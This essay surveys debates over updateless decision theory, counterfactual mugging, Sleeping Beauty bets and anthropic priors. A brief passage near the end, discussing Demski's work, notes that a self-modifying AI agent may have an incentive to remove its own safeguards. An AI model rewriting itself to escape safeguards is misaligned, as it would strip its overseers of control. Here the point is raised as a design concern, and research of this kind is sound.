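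The best case for refusing is that you know how the coin landed, and the figure of $4,950 includes winnings from a possibility you can now rule out. Everyone who pays when asked leaves $100 poorer than everyone who refuses, whereas one-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually leave richer than two-boxers. In the symmetrical version, too, the predictor has already decided about the $10,000 based on what you would do in the other case, so paying now only costs you money.

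This reply relies on the causal decision theorist's distinction between a good disposition and a rational act, which *On Functional Decision Theory* defends even for a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree that it is good to be a payer and still refuse to pay. The symmetrical version makes her position less attractive but not inconsistent.

Ordinary intuitions don't settle whether to pay the predictor. A reader of Nesov's essay described a neighbour who, while you are out, spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Several readers would pay him, but one pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with a neighbour. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes thinking of paying the predictor as something like cooperation with one's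 past self, which it treats as a consideration from outside decision theory. This makes paying less strange, although in Nesov's case the past self had never heard of the arrangement.

### Which prior, and fixed when

Paying is worth $4,950 only if nobody rewards refusal. Another reader of Nesov's essay invented a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and the first predictor otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 percent.

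When the first predictor appears and asks for money, an updateless agent must still take No-mega into account, because No-mega would have rewarded her for refusing in this situation. She must use the probability she gave No-mega before she met either predictor. If she considered the two predictors equally likely at that point, she should refuse. One reader replied that a third predictor, who rewards people for paying, is about as likely as No-mega, so their effects cancel out. This reply is also a claim about the prior, and no experience with the first predictor can test it.

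The agent must also decide when to fix the prior, because two priors that both predate the predictor's request can lead to opposite acts. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of 1/2 comes from once the coin has landed. Suppose the predictor uses last year's football match between two equal teams instead of a coin. It asks you for $100 because the home team lost, and would have paid you $10,000 if the home team had won. Under a prior from before the match, paying has an expected value of $4,950. Under a prior from last week, when you already knew the score, paying loses $100.

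Meacham considers several candidates for the credences an agent should use to choose a policy. Her first actual credences seem an arbitrary choice. He prefers her "ur-prior", the credences she ought to have with no evidence, or the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. If different people can rationally have different ur-priors, they may disagree about whether to pay.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth reports that the updateless theorists he talked to in 2025 had not agreed on a date either. An agent could start from the time when it first knew the basic facts about its universe, but it might seem that the agent could simply have made its commitments then. Wyeth answers that a real agent cannot think of every useful commitment at once, so it may have to make some retroactively.

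Wyeth prefers a different approach, in which an evidential decision theorist uses everything she knows now to choose a policy for the future. She would commit to paying if she expected the predictor to toss a coin tomorrow, but she would refuse to pay if she first heard of the game after the coin had landed tails. Wyeth thinks she loses little compared with full updatelessness, except in cases that depend on events around the time of her creation. She can also base her commitment on what she has already learned. However, an agent that could rewrite itself at birth might lock in a bad policy before it knew anything.

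Fixing the prior early also causes problems between agents. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If only one driver swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, each gets −10. Each is 90 percent confident that if she commits to going straight, the other will swerve. She therefore expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 from committing, which is better than waiting to see what the other does and settling for 1. Both commit and crash, even though each followed the best policy by her own prior.

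### Learning from a bad prior

Soto described updatelessness as a reason to avoid information, and Yudkowsky objected. He argued that an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as her past self would have wanted, and that she never needs to stay ignorant because knowing a fact doesn't force her to act on it. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, but replied that it is hard for her to decide in advance which of her acts should depend on what she learns, since she has only her prior to guide her.

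When the four conditions for agreement hold, a bad prior is equally harmful whether the agent judges a policy from before or after learning that it exists. Enough evidence will usually correct the prior if the agent gave the truth some probability. But evidence may not correct it when an act in one world earns a reward in another.

Suppose an updateless agent finds a $100 note in the street. Her prior gives a 1 percent chance that there is a rich spirit who pays $1 million to anyone who would leave such a note alone even after learning that there is no spirit. She then learns that there is no spirit. She still judges policies by her prior, under which leaving the note in this case is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking it is worth 0.99 × $100 = $99, so she leaves it. She does this even if 1 percent was far too high, whereas an ordinary Bayesian with the same mistaken prior would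 take the note once she learned that there is no spirit.

A defender can answer that the prior is at fault, since no sensible person would give the spirit a probability of 1 percent. Wyeth would welcome a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent knows a great deal, but he does not know of one. An agent could also be updateless about some kinds of information but not others. This would give her some protection against her own early mistakes, but she would lose some of the rewards that predictors offer.

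### Uncertainty about mathematics

Dai's program must also work out what follows from its own output, which is a question of logic. He assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating these consequences and leaves the subroutine's design as an open problem.

The predictor could replace the coin with a distant digit of pi that nobody has calculated. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if the digit is even. An agent who assigns each result a probability of 1/2 expects a policy of paying to gain her $4,950 on average, as before. But if the digit is odd, it is odd in every possible world, so nobody who plays this game can receive the $10,000. A defender of paying can reply that a player who meets many such games with different digits should expect to win about half of them. Whether to pay therefore depends on whether the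 agent judges her policy by this digit alone or across many digits like it.

One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes that an agent update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay after the coin toss but refuse after calculating the digit, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between observations and calculations, and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued against such a division. Soto also points out that other agents may still take advantage of what she calculates. The commenter accepts that the agent would lose some money this way.

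This seems an acceptable drawback, since the alternative is worse. Under Dai's proposal, the agent also judges policies by its earlier beliefs about mathematics. Wyeth objects that the agent might then follow a foolish policy forever because it was once wrong about some mathematics.

### Whether values can replace probabilities

Armstrong's approach raises a different problem. He avoids choosing between SSA and SIA, but the agent must now decide how to value her copies, and some of the old difficulties return in that form. For an agent who values the average, SSA's problem of choosing a reference class becomes the problem of choosing whose welfare to average. When she includes n other people who exist however the coin lands, the break-even price of the coupon becomes

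2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

This is 1/2 if there are no others, 0.57 if there is one and 0.65 if there are ten, and approaches 2/3 as the number grows. But strangers who are not involved in the bet seem irrelevant to its price.

The Doomsday argument also has a counterpart. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving a danger, in which case ten times as many people will live in total. An agent who values average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays $1 if humanity survives and one that pays $1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. A dollar raises the average ten times as much in the smaller population, so the coin coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to her, and she bets as if she expected extinction. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her preferences and denies that it gives anyone a reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities do.

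He can also argue that values were always part of the problem. The frequency Beauty gets depends on whether she counts her correct guesses or the experiments in which she guessed correctly. Sure-loss arguments for SIA assume that she adds up the winnings from all her awakenings, which a selfish or average-valuing agent would not do. If neither frequencies nor bets can settle the probability without an assumption about values, it is better to state that assumption.

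That is a good reply to someone deciding how much to pay for a coupon, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know how the coin landed. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such cases, so he would not answer further. His treatment of selfish agents is also less secure than the rest. He regards selfishness as unstable and expects that agents who could change their definition of it would want to.

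If values can explain any difference in betting, they can also explain a refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging. A woman may say that she cares only about the actual world. Before the toss, she then has reason to care about both results, because either could be actual, but after tails she has reason to keep her $100. Dai's agent, however, assigns utilities to all the possible histories at the start and keeps giving weight to those it later rules out. An updateless theorist who wants the woman to pay must persuade her to value winnings that she knows nobody will receive.

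## Must an agent answer to a standpoint it never occupied?

The theorist can try appealing to the woman's own standards. If she had considered the game before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays, so perhaps her refusal shows a fault in how she makes decisions. The general argument is:

1. A sound decision procedure does not recommend its own replacement.
2. An agent choosing beforehand would replace a procedure that updates on certain facts, such as her own existence.
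3. A procedure that updates on those facts is therefore unsound.

The second premise is true only in some cases. A roulette player planning for the case in which she survives wants her later self to update on her survival, because her situation meets the four conditions under which planning and updating agree. She would want a different procedure only if one of those conditions failed, for instance if a predictor rewarded her for what she would have done, or if copies of her made the same bet. The argument also leaves open who chooses beforehand, and it is much stronger for some earlier selves than for others.

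### Three earlier selves

Suppose the woman heard about the predictor's game yesterday and decided to pay if the coin landed tails. It lands tails, but she keeps her $100. She can't say she learned something her plan had overlooked, since she made the plan for this result. Either she is wrong to break the plan now, or she was wrong yesterday to expect that she would follow it.

Now suppose she existed yesterday but had not heard of the game. She would have made the same plan if asked, but she didn't make it. People don't usually owe money on a contract merely because they would have signed it. However, whether she heard about the game a day early seems to be a matter of luck, and the predictor's offer is the same either way. If she should pay in the first case, a defender of updateless choice can ask why this luck excuses her in the second.

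Benja Fallenstein described a version in which nobody could have made a plan. The predictor tossed its coin a million years ago. It landed tails, which made the sky blue, whereas heads would have made it green. Everyone who has looked up has therefore had evidence of the result. Fallenstein concluded in 2010 that nobody had ever had a reason to become someone who pays in this game, and so nobody should pay.

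One reader later pointed out that you can know the colour of the sky without knowing what follows from it. Before the predictor speaks, you might think people under a blue sky are equally likely to be the ones who pay or the ones who collect. A policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950, just as it did before the toss. So you may have had an earlier self with a reason to plan after all, but only if "earlier" includes the time when you knew the sky was blue and hadn't yet learned what that implied.

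### Beauty with and without a commitment

DiGiovanni (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) defends updating by asking which options an agent really has. He considers Briggs's bets for Sleeping Beauty, one on Sunday and one at each awakening. A thirder who follows EDT accepts all of them and loses about 5 however the coin lands. The table leaves out the few pennies the bookmaker adds to each bet.

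| Bets Beauty accepts | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value judged on Sunday | Value judged on waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Sunday bet only | +15 | −15 | 0 | −5 |
| Waking bet only | −20 | +10 | −5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Sunday, Beauty has nothing to update on yet. If she can commit herself then, she should accept the Sunday bet for its small gain and commit to refusing the other one. This lets her avoid the sure loss while keeping both EDT and thirding.

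If she can't commit, she wakes up with the Sunday bet already made. She now gives tails a probability of 2/3, so that bet is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 15 = −5 to her. If she accepts the waking bet too, she exchanges an expected loss of 5 for a certain loss of 5 and gains the pennies. If the coin landed tails, accepting leaves her 10 better off than refusing. She would prefer to have made neither bet, but she can't undo the Sunday one. DiGiovanni therefore sees no reason for her to refuse a bet that looks favourable just because the two bets together guarantee a loss.

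Turning down the Sunday bet wouldn't have solved her problem, because she would still have accepted the waking bet, and on Sunday that policy is also worth −5. She would therefore pay almost 5 on Sunday to be able to commit to refusing the waking bet. An updateless agent gets the same result without paying, so by Sunday's standard updating has a real cost.

Meacham objected to a similar defence of standard decision theory, arguing that an agent's success when she can bind herself does not excuse a bad result when she can't. DiGiovanni can accept this because he doesn't offer that excuse. He denies that Beauty has to meet Sunday's standard once she is awake.

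One of two replies DiGiovanni considers is that if Beauty commits to act as though she had never updated, she doesn't really use her updated belief, so it is unclear in what sense she holds it. He answers that a belief guides choices among the available acts, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable. A thirder who has committed to refusing the bet can still believe that the coin probably landed tails.

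The other reply is that, as a basic principle, an agent ought to make the decisions that are best from the earlier standpoint. DiGiovanni admits that he can't refute someone who accepts this, but he points out that the sure-loss argument then adds nothing, since such a person already believes in updateless choice and doesn't need an argument against updating.

### Later selves as separate agents

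DiGiovanni traces his view to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defended "time-slice rationality" in 2015. On this view, what is rational for you now depends on your present beliefs and values, and your earlier self has no more authority over you than another person. Like Christensen with his example of the husband and wife, Hedden thinks a joint loss by two people need not show that either was irrational. He argues that a sure-loss argument over time begs the question, because it assumes that a joint loss by one person's successive selves does show irrationality.

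In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the player to leave the small one, which holds $1,000. Before she sees the boxes, she wants to be someone who leaves the small one. Once she sees the $1 million, she can get $1,000 more by taking both.

If the agent's earlier self can really bind her to leave the small box, DiGiovanni thinks the earlier self should do so. But forming an intention is not enough to bind her. He compares it to endorsing a social norm, which does not oblige anyone else to follow it. It also doesn't help to say that the later self will leave the box because she will see that this is rational, since the two sides disagree about whether it is rational for her.

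DiGiovanni thinks everyday cases of carrying out an earlier intention are different. Usually the person has learned nothing important since forming the intention, or the intention has already settled what she will do. When we resolve to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, we also have reasons to follow through when the time comes. Someone already at the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who breaks a promise feels guilty. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone looking at both sums of money would feel worse for taking both.

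The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports the opposite intuition with a case from Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will take you to the city only if you will pay him when you arrive. You would gladly set up a bomb that blows off your arm if you fail to pay. Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip this expensive arrangement and just pay.

DiGiovanni replies with another example. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you in the city, and the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since you are already safe. DiGiovanni thinks your later self is in the same position.

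But the driver picked you up because of what he predicted you would do, and his prediction had nothing to do with your mother. If he had rescued you only because he foresaw that she would burn the money, it would be less obvious that she should refuse. DiGiovanni can still correctly say that her refusal can no longer hurt you, but the example doesn't make that answer any more convincing than it was in the original case.

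DiGiovanni also concedes that your earlier self might have good reason to persuade you that updateless choice is rational, since the belief could be useful even if it is false. He worries that people then apply the belief where it has no use. They may act on a commitment they never effectively made, or try to please an earlier self who never existed.

### Fitting beliefs to bets

A critic of updating might respond by changing Beauty's beliefs. If she follows EDT, she can avoid Briggs's sure loss by giving heads a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Carlsmith complains that some writers on anthropics seem bent on "adjusting (contorting?) their epistemology per se in order to bet a particular way". He would rather they simply bet that way. DiGiovanni cites this to support his own view, but isn't sure Carlsmith would accept his defence of Beauty's bets.

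Suppose Beauty is a thirder who follows CDT and is persuaded on Monday morning to switch to EDT. To keep her bets in line with Sunday's plan, she must raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, although she has learned nothing about the coin. If she later decides that she doesn't care about money won at other awakenings, she may have to change her credence again. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which a person's beliefs about the world should depend on her values this way.

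He also argues that the anthropic rules have support that is independent of betting. The probability of your evidence in a given world can be written as a product:

P(your evidence, given w) = P(you exist, given w) × share of observers in w who have your evidence

This assumes that if you exist, you are equally likely to be any of the observers. In the coin toss between a world of 10 people and one of 100, the second factor for "I am number 7" is ten times as large in the small world. If you were certain to exist either way, you get the result of SSA with everyone in the reference class. If your chance of existing is proportional to the population, the first factor cancels that difference, and you get the result of SIA. Someone who rejects the idea that you might have been any of the observers can keep to the minimal reference class. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with that position, but it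 is a claim about what the evidence means, not about sure losses.

A critic of DiGiovanni's essay compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint. One adds red at the start and the other adds it at the end. Each works alone, but someone who follows both gets too much red. The critic thinks combining SIA with EDT double-counts awakenings in the same way. DiGiovanni replies that SIA and EDT have different tasks, since SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. The purple paint stands for matching the best plan from the earlier standpoint, and he also rejects the assumption that this is the aim.

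DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, extends this to how people argue about decisions in general. He imagines a clever friend who goes to a casino to play a dice game whose odds are too complicated for him to work out. The friend feels strongly that he should play, so he assigns a high probability to winning. He should have settled on the probabilities before deciding whether to play.

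DiGiovanni likewise thinks a strong feeling that some act is right does not justify a decision theory. You should do something only if there are good reasons for it, so the justification has to come from those reasons. The feeling can still help you find them. It might also be a sign of good reasons that nobody has put into words, but he doubts this, because we rarely get to check such feelings against reasons that take years to discover. Meacham takes nearly the opposite view when he judges a decision rule by whether its prescriptions seem right.

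DiGiovanni suggests that his approach undermines most sure-loss arguments. These arguments show that a pattern of choices across several situations is bad, but they don't show what is wrong with any one choice or with the beliefs and values behind it. An agent who wants to avoid the pattern can do so without changing her beliefs, by making commitments that her present beliefs and values already recommend.

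This is a good objection to anyone who picks a credence because it leads to the right bets. It is weaker against someone who thinks that planning one thing and doing another is itself irrational. DiGiovanni's own examples of a reason include the thought that it seems irrational to be dynamically inconsistent, so his method requires him to consider that thought on its merits rather than dismiss it as a mere feeling about a case. The thought has most force for the woman who made a plan yesterday. It doesn't apply where nobody made a plan or could have, because nobody in that case is inconsistent over time.

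### What self-modification can bind

Fallenstein justifies updateless choice by appealing to self-modification. If you expect to face the predictor's game tomorrow, you would modify yourself today so that you pay. A decision theory under which you refuse to pay is therefore not reflectively consistent.

Becoming updateless affects only the updates an agent would make afterwards. Suppose the ten people who may decide about a charity's money learn their roles at 11 o'clock. One of them finds that she is a decider. She is an evidential decision theorist, so after updating she values "yea" at $910 and "nay" at $700. If she makes herself updateless at noon, she uses the probabilities she holds then, which still value "yea" at $910, so she says "yea" as she would have before the change. Had she made the change at 10 o'clock, she would have valued "yea" at $550 and bound herself to say "nay".

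An agent who updates and then rewrites herself thus keeps the conclusions she has already drawn. DiGiovanni made this point in an exchange with Wei Dai. DiGiovanni agrees that people who can rewrite themselves should become updateless with respect to the prior they hold when they do so. This is compatible with having updated on everything they learned earlier, including the fact that they exist.

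Dai observed that most future minds will then probably descend from ones that stopped updating long before. He found it odd that almost nobody would use a correct way of reasoning. DiGiovanni answered that those minds won't update because their predecessors bound them, whereas no predecessor has bound him. He finds it unsurprising that different acts are best for people in different positions.

This seems right, within limits. A procedure's popularity among agents whose makers chose it for them shows that it was useful to the makers, but not that an agent without a maker has misunderstood the evidence.

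Dai then raised a harder problem. You may be unsure today whether updateless choice is correct, so you resolve that if you ever conclude it is, you will apply it using today's prior rather than the one you hold by then. Nothing seems to stop you from doing this. But when you reach that conclusion, you may also think that your fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the idea. It seems like a historical accident that he didn't, and you could now correct it by acting as if he had. The same reasoning seems to apply to still earlier selves.

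DiGiovanni doubts that postponing the change would achieve what you want from it. You might hope to cooperate with other people in your present position, but by the time you act, you and they will know different things, and your choices may no longer be correlated. He also denies that his failure to make a resolution at fifteen is an accident he needs to correct. It would be a mistake from the standpoint of some hypothetical predecessor, but that standpoint isn't his. Another reader of the exchange asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them.

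That answer stops the regress, but one step earlier than some people would like. If you are excused from resolutions you never made at fifteen because of an accident of timing, then so is the woman who first heard of the predictor's game after the toss. Someone who thinks she should pay has to explain why her hypothetical resolution from yesterday counts but one from her childhood, or from before her birth, does not. Dai doesn't claim to know where to stop. He points out that a human mind doesn't run a fixed decision theory that could settle the question, and is moved by ideas that further argument may change.

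Fallenstein later came to favour paying even under a blue sky. One reason was that the predictor can work out what the people under a green sky would have done, even though they never existed. If the coin had landed the other way, we would have been the merely possible people, and the predictor would have rewarded the real ones according to its forecast of our choice. Merely possible people would reason as we do, so we can't adopt a rule for real people only. This explains how a refusal under a blue sky could matter to people under a green one. It doesn't give the woman who cares only about the actual world a reason to pay, because she knows which sky she is under.

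Fallenstein's other reason was a case in which an agent's choice is connected with her being there to make it. You wake in 2100 and find a button. Humanity has either flourished or died out, and the two were equally likely beforehand. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has forecast whether you would press. It gave you the button only if humanity flourished and it expected you to press, or humanity died out and it expected you not to. Pressing does nothing except cost you a dollar. The penalty in Fallenstein's original story was terrible, but a small one is enough.

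If you would press the button, the chance that humanity flourished and you receive it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the chance that humanity died out and you receive it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Once you have the button, the probability that humanity flourished is therefore 99 percent. If you wouldn't press, the figures are reversed and the probability is 1 percent. An evidential decision theorist who updates on having the button will press it, because pressing is evidence that humanity flourished. Beforehand, however, humanity's chance of flourishing is 50 percent whatever you do, so a policy of pressing does nothing except cost you an average of 50 cents.

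This is strong evidence against combining EDT with updating, but it doesn't show that updating is at fault. A causal decision theorist who updates doesn't press the button, because doing so has no effect on what has already happened to humanity. DiGiovanni discusses the related objection that his view encourages people to manage the news about their own situation. He accepts that this is counterintuitive, but considers it the same kind of problem EDT faces outside anthropics.

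Self-modification is a more practical concern for someone who designs an agent. *Updateless Decision Theory* warns that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. Demski studies which properties of an updateless agent persist when it can change itself, since a safeguard is of little use if the agent later has an incentive to remove it. In these cases the designer actually occupies the earlier standpoint. Her own purposes give her good reason to build an agent that won't rewrite itself unpredictably, but an agent that nobody designed can't inherit that reason.

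### Caring about oneself

The woman in the predictor's game seemed to disagree with the updateless theorist about what matters, and Paul Christiano thinks this is often the real disagreement. He imagines a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty and would like to prevent the change. On Tuesday it wants to create joy, and it makes no mistake in pursuing that. It has no more reason to serve Monday's goals than to serve a stranger's.

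Christiano believes that people change in a similar way when they learn who they are. Suppose someone copies him at seven in the morning and takes the two men to different cities, and a bell will ring in one of the cities at eight. Before eight, neither man knows which city he is in, and each cares equally about both men. When one of them hears the bell, he starts to care much more about the man who heard it.

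Now suppose the man who hears the bell can give up $1, in which case the other receives $2. At half past seven, each man values a policy of giving at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.50. After the bell, a selfish man who hears it no longer wants to give, because he would lose $1. A man who learns the same fact but meant to donate the money to a good cause still gives, since $2 does more good than $1 whoever donates it.

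*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, an agent who chooses as her earlier self would have wished is herself better off at the moment of choice. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the gain goes only to another possible self, who she no longer believes exists. Someone can accept updateless choice in the first kind of case and still ask why she should pay in counterfactual mugging.

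In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how to build an agent that cares about itself. One design gives the agent a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of the agent, so learning more about its situation never changes what it wants. Another lets the agent's goal change as it makes observations. The man with the bell seems closer to this second design, since he can't describe in advance which of two identical men he will favour.

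If human selfishness works like this, someone who becomes able to rewrite herself has three options. She could freeze her current values and go on favouring the person she now knows herself to be. She could return to the values she had before she learned who she was, and care equally about all her copies. Or she could let her values keep changing as she learns more, and accept the conflicts this causes. Dai said in his exchange with DiGiovanni that he still didn't know which to choose. He suggested that updating may be correct for people who care about themselves in this special way, which would leave open whether they should care about themselves in this way.

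The equivalence between updating and not caring can be stated exactly. Let E(w) be 1 if someone with the agent's evidence exists in world w and 0 otherwise. An agent who rules out the worlds in which E(w) is 0 maximizes

Σ P(w) × E(w) × U(w, policy) / Σ P(w) × E(w)

If her policy has no effect on E(w), the denominator is the same for every policy, and she can ignore it. She then chooses exactly as she would if she considered all the worlds but gave no weight to what happens in those where she is absent. Fallenstein proved this result and once considered it as a way to interpret updating. No bet could reveal whether such an agent thinks the other worlds are not actual or doesn't care about them.

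Indifference can also come in degrees. Suppose that after tails the woman in counterfactual mugging gives the heads world a fraction k of the weight she gives her own. With a prize of $10,000 and a price of $100, she pays if k is above 0.01. Dai imagined a prize of only $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, because the policy has an expected value of 50 cents before the coin toss, but the woman pays only if k is above about 0.99. A person with a fixed k may therefore seem to follow updateless decision theory when the prize is large and to reject it when the prize is small.

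But preferences can't explain every case, because the equivalence fails when an agent's choice affects whether she exists. Suppose a predictor will create you only if you would press a button. You value the world at 10 if you exist in it and at 12 if you don't, so you would prefer not to press. If you give no weight to worlds without you, pressing scores 10 and not pressing scores 0, so you press. Subtracting 20 from every value makes no difference to ordinary decisions, because the gaps between outcomes stay the same. But here pressing now scores −10 and not pressing still scores 0, so you don't press. An agent of this kind needs a fact about how good her non-existence is, which ordinary updating doesn't provide.

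Christiano tentatively favours updateless choice but doesn't think the wish for a stable procedure supports it much. The creature on Monday wants to prevent its goals from changing, but this gives the creature on Tuesday no further reason to help it. A reader of his essay objected that fixing a later self's values looks rather like brainwashing someone into agreement. Christiano replied that before you learn who you are, your values are a reasonable compromise among the people you might turn out to be. Another reader pointed out that some of the benefits are one-way transfers. In the bell example, a binding plan to give helps one man by $2 and costs the other $1, for which he gets nothing back.

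### A prior from before existence

A plan made before the agent existed needs probabilities, but nobody existed then to hold them. DiGiovanni says that no earlier version of him "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist". We can still stipulate what such a being would have believed. In Armstrong's incubator, the fair coin gives each world a probability of 1/2, which again raises Thomas's question about when a credence should match a known chance. But the coin doesn't determine which of the possible people you might have been, or how likely you were to exist at all.

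King tried to judge the Doomsday argument from such a standpoint. About 60 billion people, in his example, have lived so far. On one hypothesis there will be 120 billion people in total, and on the other there will be 10¹⁰⁰. Let p be the probability that a randomly generated human being turns out to be Christopher King, whom he defines by his experiences. The chance that none of the first 60 billion people is him is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 60 billion times, so the chance that at least one of them is him is

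1 − (1 − p)^(60 billion)

The formula doesn't include the number of people who come later, so the result is the same on both hypotheses. His presence among the early humans therefore favours neither.

For example, let p be one in a trillion. The chance that King appears among the first 60 billion people is about 5.8 percent. The chance that he appears at all is about 11.3 percent if there are 120 billion people and almost 100 percent if there are 10¹⁰⁰. Learning first that King exists at some time would therefore favour the longer future by about 8.8 to 1. Then learning that he appears early would favour the shorter future by the same ratio, because he would be expected to appear later in the longer one, so the two updates cancel.

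King compares this with the way SIA blocks the Doomsday argument. The main difference is that under SIA, a world's weight keeps rising in proportion to its population, whereas the probability that King appears in it can't exceed 1. In this example, SIA would favour the longer future by about 8 × 10⁸⁸ to 1 before anyone learned their place in the sequence.

King's calculation is closer still to SSA with the minimal reference class. In a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people there would be an enormous number of Kings, nearly all of them late. He asks only whether at least one King exists among the early humans, which amounts to asking whether anyone has his evidence. Someone who uses SSA with everyone in the reference class would say that this omits the relevant fact, that he is early. The calculation therefore shows what follows for someone who, before existing, wants an accurate forecast wherever a person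 with King's experiences appears, and it isn't a neutral refutation of the Doomsday argument.

One reader also questioned whether the two hypotheses make early experiences equally likely. A civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people might run many simulations of the twenty-first century. People in these simulations would have experiences like King's without being early, so his evidence would be more likely on the hypothesis with the longer future.

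King used the same method on the grabby aliens hypothesis, according to which some civilisations expand through space and leave less room for others. By this method, he is slightly less likely to appear in the first 14 billion years of the universe if such aliens exist, because they would already have taken some of the space where his civilisation might have arisen. His early arrival is therefore slight evidence against them, although the hypothesis was meant to explain why we are early.

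King has two reservations about these results. First, nobody could remember or reflect on anything before the universe began, so an agent who accepts the Doomsday argument never held the earlier view she is supposed to have abandoned and is not, strictly speaking, reflectively inconsistent. Second, he sees no reason why a version of himself from before he existed should have the same prior as he does now. He also knows of at least one unusual rule that avoids his argument, and he can find no reflective inconsistency in it. The rule applies SSA only to the observable universe and excludes observers who arise by random fluctuation.

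The second reservation matters because his calculation leaves the starting odds as they were. Whether King, before existing, gave the longer future a probability of one half or one in a million, he should keep that figure after learning that he is early. A person who exists can defend her prior by pointing to what she knew when she held it, but a prior from before existence has no such history. Anyone who recommends such a prior has to argue for it directly, and others can reject it without breaking any plan of their own.
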